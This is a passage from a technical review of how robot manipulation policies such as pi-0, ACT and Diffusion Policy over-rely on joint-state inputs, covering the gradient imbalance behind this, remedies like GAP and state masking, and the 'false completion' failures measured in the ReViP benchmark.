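Wider views helped, most of all when the holder had moved sideways and might be outside a narrow view. Removing the overhead camera worked best, and it made more difference in harder tests. It raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on a 100 cm table, from 0% to 80% with the holder moved by 20 cm, and from 47% to 87% with the holder raised to twice its height.

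An overhead camera shares some of the state's drawback, since its images also reveal where the arm is. Those images change whenever the table or holder moves, whereas the arm can bring a wrist camera toward a moved holder until the view is familiar again. Zhao and colleagues attribute the overhead camera's harm to unfamiliar images. The policy could also have learned a shortcut, such as moving the hand to a certain part of the overhead image, and success rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

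Removing the overhead camera is safe only if the wrist cameras capture everything the task requires. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026) compared six camera arrangements on a real two-armed robot running pi-0.5. Wide-angle wrist cameras alone were a strong baseline. Adding a cropped view from a head camera helped mainly when the wrist cameras had a restricted view or the robot had to locate objects across the whole workspace. The wide-angle view seemed to need more data, since its advantage appeared only with the largest set of demonstrations.

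Policies without a state can also be sensitive to other visual changes. Zhao and colleagues warn that moving the robot and table to a new background may require more training, and that an idle second arm sometimes moves unexpectedly when its camera shows something new. *Adapt3R* (2025) measures the effect of removing the state in LIBERO, using policies that convert camera images into a cloud of 3D points positioned relative to the hand. In the original scenes, removing it raised success by at most about one percentage point. Joint readings stay correct when a camera moves, just as wrist images stay familiar when a table is raised. After the largest change in camera position, ACT succeeded 76% of the time with the state and 45% without it, and Diffusion Policy 78% and 40%.

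### Keeping the state in another form

These results are a reason to keep the state but change how the policy receives it. The simulated comparison by Zhao, Chen and colleagues, which found small gains from the current state on single-step kitchen tasks, provides another reason. On 20 tasks that combined two or three steps, pi-0.5 succeeded in 28.4% of runs without a state and 39.0% when the part of the network that generates actions received the last eight state readings. A control version that received the current reading eight times reached only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from information about how the arm had been moving. The tests used new episodes of the training tasks, so they don't show whether the gain would hold if the layout changed.

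One option is to measure the state from a different starting point. Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *When Absolute State Fails*, worked with a shop robot whose arm travels on a horizontal and a vertical rail behind the shelves. It had to pick up a bottle and stand it upright. They trained a version of ACT on 2,500 demonstrations, about 70 hours of data, and compared three ways of encoding the two rail positions. The first version used absolute states and actions. The episode-relative version subtracted the rail position at the start of the episode, $s_0$, from every later state and action:

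$$s'_t=s_t-s_0,\qquad a'_t=a_t-s_0$$

The version without a rail state expressed each chunk of actions relative to the rail position at the start of that chunk. All three versions kept absolute values for the arm's own joints.

At familiar shelf positions, the episode-relative policy succeeded in 50% of trials, the policy without a rail state in 20%, and the absolute policy in 5% (one trial in 20). At new positions, which also involved new types of bottle, the episode-relative policy succeeded in 25% of trials and the policy without a rail state in 20%. The absolute policy moved so dangerously there that the researchers stopped its trials and scored them as zero. On a four-point scale for partial progress, the episode-relative policy fell from 3.30 to 2.94 at new positions, while the policy without a rail state rose from 2.25 to 2.56. The episode-relative policy was better overall, but its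 lead was smaller at new positions.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the state, because the action encoding changed too. Measuring actions afresh for each chunk may let small errors build up, and Alvarez and colleagues did see drift in stages that needed precision when the policy had no rail state. The horizontal reading also hardly changed within an episode, so subtracting its starting value left it close to zero throughout and effectively removed it.

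The same subtraction would solve the raised-table problem only if the hand always starts at the same height $h_0$ above the table. Its relative reading is then $(H+h_t)-(H+h_0)=h_t-h_0$, and the table's height $H$ cancels out. This has the same effect as the shift that restored pi-0 to 30 out of 30, but nobody has to measure the table. If the hand instead always starts at the same height above the floor, $H$ does not cancel and the reading near the pen is still 10 cm off.

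*PALM* (2026) describes a policy that keeps the hand's height as an input but drops its two horizontal coordinates, because a new workspace may put those coordinates outside their training range and images can supply the same information. This choice would not have helped on the raised table, where the height reading caused the failures.

Another option is to tie the state to the images. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *GeoProp*, use the camera's known position to calculate where the hand should appear in the picture. Their method, also called GeoProp, takes the image features at that point and gives them to the policy in place of the usual list of numbers. It also uses the state to adjust the features at that one point, and extrapolates the hand's recent movement to pick out features at the place it should reach next. They compared GeoProp with an ordinary state input and with no state,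 and found these success rates:

| Policy and tasks | No state | Ordinary state | GeoProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, 63 simulated tasks | 68.1% | 66.8% | 75.3% |
| The same with a larger image network | 62.3% | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| pi-0, 7 simulated tasks | 61.7% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Diffusion Policy, 4 real tasks | 28.8% | 38.8% | 50.0% |
| pi-0, 4 real tasks | 42.5% | 43.8% | 53.8% |

With Diffusion Policy, the ordinary state input did slightly worse than no state input in simulation, but 10 points better on the real robot. Each real-robot figure comes from only 80 trials. GeoProp scored highest in every row, and enlarging the ordinary state encoder to match GeoProp's size gained only half a point for Diffusion Policy, so extra capacity does not explain the result. GeoProp needs an accurately calibrated camera, though in simulation it kept its advantage with errors of up to 2.5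 cm in the camera's position or 1.5 degrees in its angle. It can also fail when an object hides the hand. In a simulated task where the lid of a box covers the gripper, success fell from 48% to 40% with the smaller image network.

*Think Proprioceptively* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the state to help decide which parts of the image the policy processes. Its system, ThinkProprio, converts each state value into one of 256 tokens from the language model's existing vocabulary. The instruction and the state then each select image patches, the instruction mostly those showing objects and destinations, and the state mostly those showing the gripper and whatever it is touching. On CALVIN, a simulated test in which the robot attempts chains of five tasks, the system kept about 12% of the patches and completed an average of 4.52 tasks per chain.

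Very little of that came from the state as an ordinary input. A policy without the state completed 4.44 tasks, as did one that received the state only in the part that generates actions. Feeding the state into the language model through a newly trained layer reduced this to 4.15, while using the vocabulary tokens alone raised it to 4.48. On 14 real tasks with 20 trials each, ThinkProprio succeeded 88.9% of the time, against 80.7% for FLOWER, an existing VLA. FLOWER already had a state input, so the gap reflects the whole design, including the patch selection.

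Neither GeoProp nor ThinkProprio has been tested on relocation, as in the raised-table test. Both still give the network the hand's absolute position or the arm's joint angles in some form, so a policy could learn to associate these inputs with remembered movements.

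## When vision stops guiding the arm, and how training causes it

Two papers from 2024 disagree about whether a policy should receive the state. Ghosh and colleagues, who built Octo, thought that including it generally made their policies worse. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers*, found that it helped. Their network, HPT, learns from up to 52 datasets drawn from different robots, simulations and videos of people. It converts the images and the state into 16 tokens each before passing them to the shared part of the network.

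Neither the HPT paper nor the one by Ghosh and colleagues is strong evidence about state inputs in general. The HPT result comes from one real-world task, in which an arm sweeps leftovers onto a plate. A policy trained from scratch scored 26.7% without the state and 43.3% with it. A pretrained policy scored 63.3% when it received the state only in the final training on the task, and 70.0% when it had also received it in pretraining. The task had about 100 demonstrations, there were few trials, and the robot started each one in the same pose. Ghosh and colleagues gave no figures, and two of their fine-tuned policies did receive body readings, one for inserting a peg and one for picking up a block.

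Lu and colleagues set out to explain the disagreement. They trained a vision-only policy on images and a combined policy on images and the state. The combined policy did worse on all eight simulated tasks, averaging 62.8% against 72.6%. On six real tasks, it succeeded in 52 of 120 trials, compared with 76 of 120 for the vision-only policy. The objects started in random positions, but the gripper always started in the same place.

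### Ten timesteps under another policy

To find out when the state hurt performance, the researchers used a simulated assembly task in which an arm picks up a part, carries it to a base and fits it on. The vision-only policy controlled the arm except during one window of ten timesteps, when the combined policy controlled it instead. Both policies worked from the same observations. The researchers varied the window's position in the task and measured the success rate for each position.

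A window during a steady movement, such as moving forward, made little difference, but one at the point where the robot had to locate the base or fit the part noticeably lowered success. The drops shown in the chart were 7 to 14%, according to the blog post *The state shortcut*. Lu and colleagues call these moments motion transitions, because the arm stops one movement and starts another. They conclude that the combined policy makes little use of its cameras when it has to find a target.

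Another possible explanation is that errors matter more at the transitions. An arm that drifts slightly while moving forward has time to correct itself, while an arm that drifts during fitting may knock the part off the base. Any less accurate policy would then cause most of its failures at the transitions, whatever the reason for its errors. Switching in a vision-only policy of similar overall skill would be a useful control. Lu and colleagues instead repeated the experiment with a combined policy trained with their remedy, and success changed only slightly. This shows that switching policies at a transition is not harmful in itself. But the second policy was also much better at the whole task (94% against 75%), so it would have caused fewer failures under either explanation.

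### Why the image branch learns less

The proposed cause lies in how the network learns. The combined policy has two branches, one that turns the images into features $f_v$ and one that turns the state into features $f_s$. It joins the two lists of features end to end and passes them to a final network that outputs the action. When a linear layer receives two joined lists, its output is the sum of one term for each list. Lu and colleagues therefore write the predicted action as

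$$\hat a=\big(\psi_s(f_s)+\psi_v(f_v)\big)\,W+b$$

where $\psi_s$ and $\psi_v$ are the two parts of the first layer, and $W$ and $b$ stand for the layers after it. (This simplifies those later layers, which are not linear.) With a squared-error loss, the gradient for the image branch's parameters $\omega_v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \omega_v}=2(\hat a-a)\cdot\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial f_v}\cdot\frac{\partial f_v}{\partial \omega_v}$$

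The state branch's gradient has the same first factor, the error $\hat a-a$. If the state branch quickly learns to predict most of the action, the error shrinks, and so do both gradients. The image branch then changes little, even if its features are still poor.

For example, suppose a policy predicts the action as $\hat a=w_s s+w_v v$, where the state signal $s$ equals the correct action and the image signal $v$ equals one tenth of it. Either signal would be enough alone, with $w_s=1$ or $w_v=10$. Both weights start at zero, and each weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so $w_v$ grows a tenth as fast as $w_s$. Training stops when $w_s+0.1\,w_v=1$, which gives $w_s\approx0.99$ and $w_v\approx0.099$. The image signal then contributes $0.1\times0.099$, or about 1% of the prediction.

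Lu and colleagues think robot data resembles this example. When a gripper closes, a few image pixels change, while the gripper reading in the state goes from fully open to fully closed. They also used R3M, an existing image network, to extract features from frames of a task in which the arm threads a pin through a hole. They found that these features varied less around motion transitions.

However, the derivation does not explain the whole finding. The state does not include where objects are, so the state alone should predict the action badly when the robot has to find one. The error should then stay large and keep training the image branch. To explain why vision fails at the transitions in particular, we must add that these frames are a small part of each demonstration and contain only slight visual differences, so learning from them is slow.

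The optimiser also affects the size of the imbalance. The formulas describe plain gradient descent, but the researchers trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of its recent size. A parameter whose gradient is always ten times smaller than another's therefore takes steps of about the same size. In the example above, both weights would grow equally fast and end near 0.91. The image signal would still contribute only about 9% of the prediction, up from 1% with plain gradient descent.

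With the remedy, which discouraged reliance on the state, the loss fell more slowly at first but ended lower than with ordinary training. If relying on the state had been the best way to fit the demonstrations, the loss should have ended higher. Ordinary training apparently produced a worse fit than the same network could reach, which favours an explanation based on the training process over one based on the information in the data.

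### Earlier work on competing inputs

Lu and colleagues cite *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022), which studies networks that classify examples using two inputs, such as a picture and a text. Each input usually identifies the class but is sometimes too weak to do so alone. Each has its own single-layer encoder, and the network adds the encoders' outputs. Huang and colleagues proved that when gradient descent trains the encoders together, with high probability only some of them learn good features. The same encoders learn well when trained separately, so the joint network can have a higher test error than a network with one input.

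They also trained networks to classify items from pictures, text, or both. The better of the two single-input networks beat the joint one. For a few classes, such as "fabric", the image encoder from the joint network gave zero accuracy, although an image network trained by itself did fairly well.

This supports the idea that one input can stop another from being learned, but not the claim that the simpler input wins. In the proof, the input that better matches its encoder's random starting weights wins. If the same were true of robot policies, some training runs should produce policies that rely on the camera and others should produce policies that rely on the state, and the results should vary widely. But the combined policy's success rates had standard deviations of only 1 to 3 points over five random seeds. If those seeds covered training as well as testing, something more systematic than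 chance determined which input the policy relied on. The proof is also limited to classification with one-layer encoders, which is very different from training a policy to output continuous movements.

### Testing the image branch by itself

Lu and colleagues also tested more directly what the image branch had learned. They took this branch from a trained combined policy, froze it, and trained a new final network to choose actions from its features alone, which they call linear probing. They did the same with a branch trained with GAP, their remedy. The last column of the table below shows the ordinary vision-only policy for comparison.

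| Task | Image branch, no remedy | Image branch, GAP | Vision-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 61% | 74% | 83% |
| Assembly, objects moved | 45% | 69% | 78% |
| Threading | 26% | 41% | 44% |
| Threading, objects moved | 14% | 27% | 32% |

The image branch learned worse features when trained alongside the state than it would have learned alone, and the remedy recovered more than half of the difference. This is stronger evidence than the switching experiment because it does not depend on how much error the task tolerates at a particular moment.

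A low score could still have a harmless cause. If the state branch's input includes how far the gripper is open, the image branch doesn't need to learn it, and a policy built on image features alone will lack that information. This division of labour can't easily explain the assembly results with moved objects, because the state doesn't contain the objects' positions. In that test, the score fell by 16 points without the remedy and by 5 with it, which is close to the vision-only policy's drop. In the threading task, moving the objects lowered all three policies' scores by similar amounts, between 12 and 14 points. A probe trained to predict each object's position would distinguish the two explanations better than one trained to output actions.

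### Slowing down the state branch

GAP (Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance) keeps the state input but limits how fast the state branch learns, especially around motion transitions.

1. It describes the robot's motion between two timesteps by the changes in the hand's position, its orientation and the gripper opening.
2. An algorithm for change-point detection divides each demonstration into stretches of steady movement. For a stretch from $t_1$ to $t_2$, it adds up a cost for every small movement inside it. The cost is lowest when the small movement points the same way as the stretch as a whole. If the hand's position changes by $P$ and its orientation by $\Theta$ over the whole stretch, and by $\Delta p$ and $\Delta\theta$ in the small movement, the main terms of the cost are $-\cos(P,\Delta p)$ and $-\alpha\cos(\Theta,\Delta\theta)$. Each cosine is that of the angle between the two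 changes, and $\alpha$ is a weight, normally 1. A very small further term covers the gripper.
3. An LSTM, a network designed for sequences, learns from these boundaries to estimate the probability $\rho$ that a given timestep belongs to a transition. The boundaries are abrupt but real transitions are gradual, so the training penalises errors near a boundary less.
4. During the first 50 of 100 passes through the data, the method shrinks the updates to the state branch, and shrinks them more when $\rho$ is high. The image branch trains normally.

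The detected boundaries included 97% of those that human annotators marked, and 73% of the detected boundaries matched a human one. Lu and colleagues attribute the extra boundaries to changes in motion that people overlook because they divide a task by its meaning. Using the human labels instead lowered success on seven of the eight simulated tasks.

The printed rule for updating the state branch's parameters $\omega_s$ is

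$$\omega_s^{j+1}=\omega_s^{j}-\lambda(1-\rho)\,\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\omega_s^{j})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In this rule, a smaller $\lambda$ means smaller updates to the state branch and so a stronger adjustment. The paper's text has it the other way round. It blames poor results at small values of $\lambda$ on "insufficient attenuation" of the state's gradients, and training collapse at large values on too much adjustment. A rule that would fit the text is to multiply the update by $1-\lambda\rho$. The next table gives the size of the update under both rules when $\rho=0.5$, as a share of the normal update, along with the success rates for each $\lambda$.

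| $\lambda$ | Update, printed rule | Update, rule that fits the text | Assembly | Threading | Banana into box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 77% | 41% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 90% | 91% | 57% | 60% |
| 0.3 (default) | 15% | 85% | 94% | 53% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 80% | 96% | 49% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 60% | 70% | 37% | 50% |
| No adjustment | 100% | 100% | 75% | 33% | 50% |

The success rates fit the printed rule somewhat better. Under the other rule, reducing the update from 95% to 90% of normal would have raised success at threading from 41% to 57%, which is hard to believe. Under the printed rule, the worst results come from the mildest adjustment and from one that almost stops the state branch from learning. But the printed rule does not explain why training would collapse at 0.8, which under that rule is the setting closest to ordinary training. The difference matters for reusing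 the method, because under the printed rule, changing $\lambda$ in the direction the text recommends would have the opposite of the intended effect.

GAP may depend less on the phases of movement than the paper's text suggests. The text describes an adjustment for each timestep, but the published algorithm averages $\rho$ over a batch of 128 training examples before it applies the rule. Since $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and if the examples are random timesteps, the batch average has a standard deviation of at most $0.5/\sqrt{128}\approx0.04$. Nearly every batch would then get the same adjustment, and GAP would amount to a lower learning rate for the state branch in the first half of training.

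The ablations, in which the researchers changed one part of the method at a time, don't settle this. Randomly shifting the detected boundaries hardly changed the results (88% instead of 91% on one task, 49% instead of 52% on another, and no change on a third), as you would expect if timing mattered little. Replacing the detection method with a clustering algorithm did much more harm, but it may also have changed the average value of $\rho$. The ablations lack a control policy whose state branch learns more slowly throughout the first half. The length of that first stage mattered a great deal. With 10 passes of adjustment instead of 50, success at assembly was 77%, and with 90 passes it was 72%.

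### How well the remedy works

Lu and colleagues compared GAP with three other ways of combining the inputs. One blanks the state at random during training, which they adapted from the two-armed robot model RDT-1B. Another trains the image features to predict the next camera frames as well. The third, MS-Bot, gives the policy information about which stage of the task it has reached. These are the success rates in simulation, in per cent:

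| Task | Vision only | Combined | State masked | Frame prediction | MS-Bot | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| Assembly | 82.6 | 74.6 | 89.2 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 94.2 |
| Disassembly | 84.4 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 87.8 | 91.4 |
| Push-wall | 63.2 | 54.4 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 66.2 | 73.6 |
| Bin picking | 63.2 | 48.8 | 60.4 | 54.4 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
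| Hammer into drawer | 85.8 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 71.2 | 87.6 | 91.0 |
| Stacking | 65.8 | 54.6 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 69.4 | 77.6 |
| Threading | 43.6 | 33.2 | 47.2 | 45.4 | 51.2 | 53.0 |
| Average | 72.6 | 62.8 | 73.3 | 66.6 | 76.7 | 80.7 |

GAP had the highest score on every task but one. On the real robots, it succeeded in 99 of 120 trials, compared with 86 for MS-Bot, 76 for vision only and 70 for the masked state. Its lead was largest in tasks where the robot often changes movement. In lifting a lid and pouring, for example, GAP succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and MS-Bot in 10.

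The exception is push-wall, in which the arm pushes a cylinder to a point behind a wall. Random masking scored 79.2% and GAP 73.6%. The policy needs vision to find the cylinder, but it should rely on a remembered position to finish the movement, because the cameras cannot see the target point and it was in the same place in every test. Masking may suit this combination because it makes the image branch learn to work alone on some training examples but leaves the state available when the policy runs. This advantage may depend on the final network, since GAP scored 88% and masking 83% with a different one that generates actions by removing noise.

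The remedy also worked on Octo. Fine-tuned on four of the simulated tasks, Octo averaged 83% with images alone, 73% with the state added and 90% with the state and GAP. These results quantify the remark by Ghosh and colleagues, though for fine-tuning on single tasks rather than pretraining.

Changing how the network combined its inputs had a large effect on one task, assembly. In a separate comparison, adding the image and state features together instead of joining them end to end raised success to 95% without any remedy, well above the vision-only policy's 82%. A third method, in which one input rescales the features of the other, reached 91%. The gradient argument applies to added features at least as well as to joined ones, so it implies that adding them should have hurt performance on assembly, where it clearly helped. On most of the other tasks, both alternatives did worse than vision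 alone.

This sensitivity to design could partly explain why the HPT and Octo papers disagree. Their networks take in the state differently, and Lu and colleagues reversed the result on one task by changing only how the state entered the network. In the kitchen tests of pi-0.5 by Zhao and colleagues, the effect of the state also depended on where it entered. On doors, drawers and similar moving parts, adding the state improved results by up to 6.1 points, with the largest gain when it was fed into the vision-language model alongside the image and text tokens. On knobs and switches, that same version did 1.2 points worse than the one without the state. These changes are all smaller than the ones Lu and colleagues found. Pi-0.5's extensive pretraining may have made its image features harder to displace than those of a small network trained on 100 to 500 demonstrations.

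### Hiding the state at random

Random masking is simpler than GAP because it needs no phases or LSTM. In Lu and colleagues' simulated tasks, it raised the combined policy's average from 62.8% to 73.3%, recovering everything lost by adding the state, though they describe its benefit as minimal. The benefit probably also depends on how often training hides the state.

*SLA* (2026) measures this for a large policy on all 50 tasks of the simulated benchmark RoboTwin. The policy was trained on clean scenes and tested on both clean and randomly altered ones.

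| Share of training examples without the state | Clean scenes | Altered scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.5% | 20.7% | 38.1% |
| 25% | 86.0% | 72.3% | 79.2% |
| 50% | 66.5% | 41.3% | 53.9% |
| 75% | 72.1% | 51.6% | 61.9% |
| 100% | 62.4% | 50.9% | 56.7% |

Masking the state 25% of the time more than doubled the average and beat removing the state altogether by more than 20 points. Every amount of masking was better than none. Masking 75% of the time did better than 50%, and there is no obvious mechanism for a dip in the middle. Differences between training runs may account for some of it, so the exact optimum is uncertain. Still, results vary so much across masking rates that comparing GAP with a single rate can't show which approach is better in general.

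Heavy masking can also remove a policy's dependence on the state without improving the policy. *The state shortcut* reports a trial in which training hid the state 80% of the time. The test for reliance on the state was to replace the reading with its average over the dataset. This raised the ordinary policy's error in predicting the first action from 3.94 to 24.08. The masked policy's error barely changed, from 8.56 to 8.11, but with the correct state it was more than twice the ordinary policy's. The post concludes that "dropout kills the shortcut without teaching the replacement". This is one informal experiment, and it measured prediction error on recordings. As the driving studies showed, a policy can predict recorded actions worse and still perform better when it runs.

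Newer methods differ in what they hide and when. *Recovering the View* (2026) uses random masking to train a robot that has to move its camera to see past an obstacle. Without masking, the policy could learn to link arm positions with the camera movements in the demonstrations and ignore what is blocking the view. Each mask hides the robot's whole state for an entire training window, so the policy can't recover it from a neighbouring timestep. After training, the policy always receives the state.

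*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) measures how much attention the action-generating part of the network gives each input at each training step, rather than assuming that the state is the problem. It then hides the dominant input in some of the examples at the next step. The probability of hiding it rises from zero to a maximum and returns to zero, so the policy finishes training with all its inputs. A second loss term rewards spreading attention more evenly. Attention is an imperfect measure of influence, since a network can attend to an input without that input affecting its action.

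### Moved objects and coloured light

If the combined policy relies too little on its cameras, its success rate should drop most when objects are in new positions. Lu and colleagues tested this by placing objects outside the range of positions in the demonstrations. In the bin-picking task, the vision-only policy's success rate fell from 63% to 59%, the combined policy's from 49% to 32%, and the GAP policy's from 70% to 67%. With a real cube, the same change reduced the combined policy's successes from 11 to 7 out of 20 trials, and the vision-only policy's from 14 to 12.

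The researchers also changed the appearance of the scene and left the objects within their usual range. These are the results for the assembly task:

| Change | Vision only | Combined | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 75% | 94% |
| Objects moved | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| New table colour | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| New object colour | 75% | 76% | 83% |
| Coloured spotlights | 73% | 74% | 90% |

Under coloured spotlights, the vision-only policy lost 10 points and the combined policy lost less than one, which left them equal. The light changes the images but not the joint readings, so the joint readings offset part of the visual disturbance. With the real cube, the vision-only policy had 3 fewer successes out of 20 under the light and the combined policy had 1 fewer, though differences that small could be chance.

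Dependence on the state therefore hurts a policy when an object has moved but helps when the images are misleading. GAP had the highest success rate under every change in both tasks, which suggests that its image branch could locate the objects while the state still made the policy less sensitive to changes in colour and light. All of these tests changed the scene before the robot started, and none moved or removed an object after the policy had begun to act on it.

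## An empty gripper: policies that carry on without the object

A robot that drops a cup on the way to a box has to go back and pick up the cup. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, found that VLAs often move the empty gripper on to the box instead, a fault they call false completion. They attribute it to overreliance on the state input, which can change as usual during a task even when the object is gone.

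### What counts as false completion

The definition has two conditions. At time $t$, let $I_t$ be the camera images, and let $G(I_t)$ be 1 if they show that the robot has reached the goal and 0 if they do not. Let $d_t$ be 1 if the policy has declared the task complete. False completion then means

$$d_t=1\quad\text{and}\quad G(I_t)=0$$

Policies such as pi-0 have no output for declaring a task complete, so Li and colleagues treat $d_t$ as a conceptual marker that equals 1 when the policy's actions have stopped changing much. A robot that stops over the box without the cup meets both conditions, but so does one that gets stuck halfway to the cup. Li and colleagues also use the term more loosely, for a policy that moves on to the next step after the previous one has failed. Such a robot is still moving, so it does not yet meet the first condition.

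### Closing the gripper too early

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues ran a conflict test on a real arm. pi-0 had learned from 50 demonstrations to pick up a cup from a plate and put it in a box. The policy received two camera images, six joint positions and one number for the gripper. The researchers made the gripper close near the cup without holding it, so the gripper reading suggested a grasp while the images showed the cup still on its plate. They recorded whether the arm went on to the box or back to the cup, then repeated the test with the joint positions and gripper number all set to zero.

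| State input | Went on to the box | Went back to the cup | Success in normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 70% |
| Set to zero | 17 of 50 | 33 of 50 | 40% |

Changing the state input changed the robot's behavior in more than half of the trials, so the state had a large causal effect on the decision to move on. The demonstrations make this shortcut easy to learn. If the gripper closed on the cup in every demonstration, then "gripper closed, so go to the box" predicts the recorded actions as well as a rule that checks for the cup.

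The images may support a similar shortcut, since a wrist camera can show the closed fingers as well as the cup. This could explain why the robot still went on to the box in 17 trials with the state zeroed. The state may also have contained evidence of the miss, because fingers can usually close further on nothing than around a cup. If so, the policy failed to use that evidence even though it depended on the state, and the underlying problem would be that the demonstrations contained no missed grasps.

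### What a zeroed state can show

Li and colleagues conclude that zeroing the state made the policy rely more on vision, and that the fall in normal success from 70% to 40% shows how much the state contributes. Both conclusions are questionable because a row of zeros is itself an input, which pi-0 probably never received in training. The unfamiliar input, rather than the missing information, could have lowered the success rate. In the raised-table experiments, policies trained without a state did as well in familiar layouts as those trained with one.

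The return to the cup is ambiguous too. Zero is a possible gripper reading, and depending on how the system scales its inputs, it may be closer to "open" than to "closed". If so, zeroing the state corrected the false signal that the gripper was holding something, and even a policy that ignored its cameras might have gone back to where the cup usually stands.

Tests that use black camera images have the same problem. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) reports that a two-camera policy failed in all 200 trials when a black image replaced its outside view. This shows that the policy relied on that view, but not how much information the view contributes. Zhao and colleagues avoided the problem in their kitchen comparison by training each version separately.

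Results from LIBERO show how much the effect of removing the state can vary. Li and colleagues zeroed pi-0's state there as well. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) did a similar test on a much smaller policy that generates its actions in a single step. These are the success rates:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0 | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| pi-0, state zeroed | 94.8% | 95.8% | 90.6% | 80.6% |
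| Small policy | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
| Small policy, no state | 33.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% |

Pi-0 lost 3.7 points on average, far less than the 30 it lost on the real arm. Without the state, the small policy failed at most tasks, although it still predicted recorded actions about as accurately as the full version did. To find out whether its failed runs could still succeed, the researchers restored the simulator to moments just before the grasp in those runs and let each version continue. The version with the state completed the task 94.4% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the version without it. They tentatively suggest that the state helps more by presenting information in a form that is easy to learn from than by adding information.

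Pi-0's small drop in performance in LIBERO is also relevant to the rest of Li and colleagues' argument, because they built their benchmark from LIBERO tasks. Since Pi-0 does nearly as well there with its state zeroed, it can't depend on the state for much of its normal behaviour, but it might still follow the state when the two inputs disagree.

A cleaner intervention is to change one reading to another value that occurs in training. Yu (2026), in *VREgo*, did this with a simulated arm that had to put a block on a tray and then a cube on the block. The policy had learned from recordings of a person doing the task in a virtual-reality headset. It received an image, the object positions, the hand's pose and whether the hand was open or closed. Yu repeated each of the policy's 155 predictions from one episode with altered inputs. Switching only the open-or-closed reading reversed the next gripper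 command in 146 of them, while blanking the image reversed none. The test covered only one episode, and the policy needed the image less because it received the object positions separately.

In Yu's task, dependence on the gripper reading caused the opposite fault, in which the robot put the block on the tray but did not let go. With the gripper closed, the policy nearly always planned to open it, but only at the 48th of 50 predicted steps. The robot carried out the first eight steps, during which the hand stood still, and then predicted again from the same situation, so it never reached the step that opened the gripper. In 49 of 100 test layouts, it held the block until time ran out. Yu compares this to the copycat problem in driving and walking policies.

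A retrained version did let go, but it sometimes closed the gripper short of the cube and moved to the block empty. Yu traced this to the software around the policy, which recorded the nearest object as held whenever the gripper closed within 20 cm of it, so the policy received the wrong position for the cube. An empty gripper moving to the goal therefore does not prove that a policy ignores its cameras.

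### Dropped, swapped and rearranged objects

Li and colleagues built the False-Completion Benchmark to measure the fault more widely. It consists of eight LIBERO tasks in which the researchers keep the instruction the same but disturb the scene in one of three ways.

- **Object drop (five tasks).** Once the gripper has been closing for a set time, the simulator forces it open and the object falls. The objects are a piece of cheese, a block of butter, a bottle of salad dressing, a carton of orange juice and a bowl inside a cabinet. The policy gets 30 to 50 extra steps to recover.
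- **Distractor swap (two tasks).** The cheese and the butter change places, and the robot has to fetch whichever one the instruction names.
- **Relayout (one task).** A bowl and the plate it belongs on both move to new positions.

The drop tasks come closest to the early-closing test, but they create a weaker conflict. When the simulator forces the gripper open, the gripper reading also changes, so for a moment the state and the images both indicate that the object is gone. Only the arm's position still matches the carrying stage. The swap and the relayout test relocation. A policy can fail them by going to a remembered place without ever having an empty gripper.

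These are the average success rates for each kind of disturbance:

| Policy | Drop | Swap | Relayout | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 13% | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 25% | 6% | 18% | 19% |
| pi-0 | 38% | 15% | 70% | 36% |
| pi-0-FAST | 37% | 40% | 84% | 44% |
| ReViP | 62% | 37% | 84% | 59% |
| ReViP, larger observer | 65% | 39% | 88% | 62% |

(Pi-0-FAST is a version of pi-0 that outputs its actions as tokens. ReViP is Li and colleagues' remedy, which they added to pi-0.)

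The table gives rates of task success, which could be quite different from rates of false completion. A robot that goes back for the dropped butter but fumbles the second grasp counts as a failure, as does one that carries on with an empty gripper. Pi-0 succeeded in 78% of trials after dropping the cheese but only 24% after dropping the butter, even though the simulator caused both drops in the same way. Many of the failures must therefore come from the difficulty of finding and regrasping the particular object.

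OpenVLA had the lowest score and failed every swap trial. It has no state input, so its failures must have come from another fault, such as remembered positions that it could recognise from the images alone. The same faults could explain some of pi-0's failures. Benchmarking pi-0 with and without its state input, preferably with a policy trained separately for each case, would give a better estimate of how many failures the state causes.

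### A second model that describes progress

ReViP keeps the state input and adds information about task progress. A separate vision-language model, which Li and colleagues call the observer, receives the instruction and an image from the outside camera. It describes the condition of the robot and the objects, and the current stage of the task. After a drop, for example, it might report that the robot is not holding the cream cheese and that the next step is to locate it.

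The policy does not read this description as text. ReViP takes the observer's internal features, averages or otherwise pools them into one vector $z_t$, and passes that vector through a small network that produces a scale $\gamma_t$ and a shift $\beta_t$. These adjust the policy's image and instruction features $P_t$:

$$\tilde P_t=P_t+\alpha\,(\gamma_t\odot P_t+\beta_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number that sets the strength of the adjustment. If a feature has the value 2, its scale is 0.5, its shift is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new value is 2.5. The unchanged state then joins the adjusted features.

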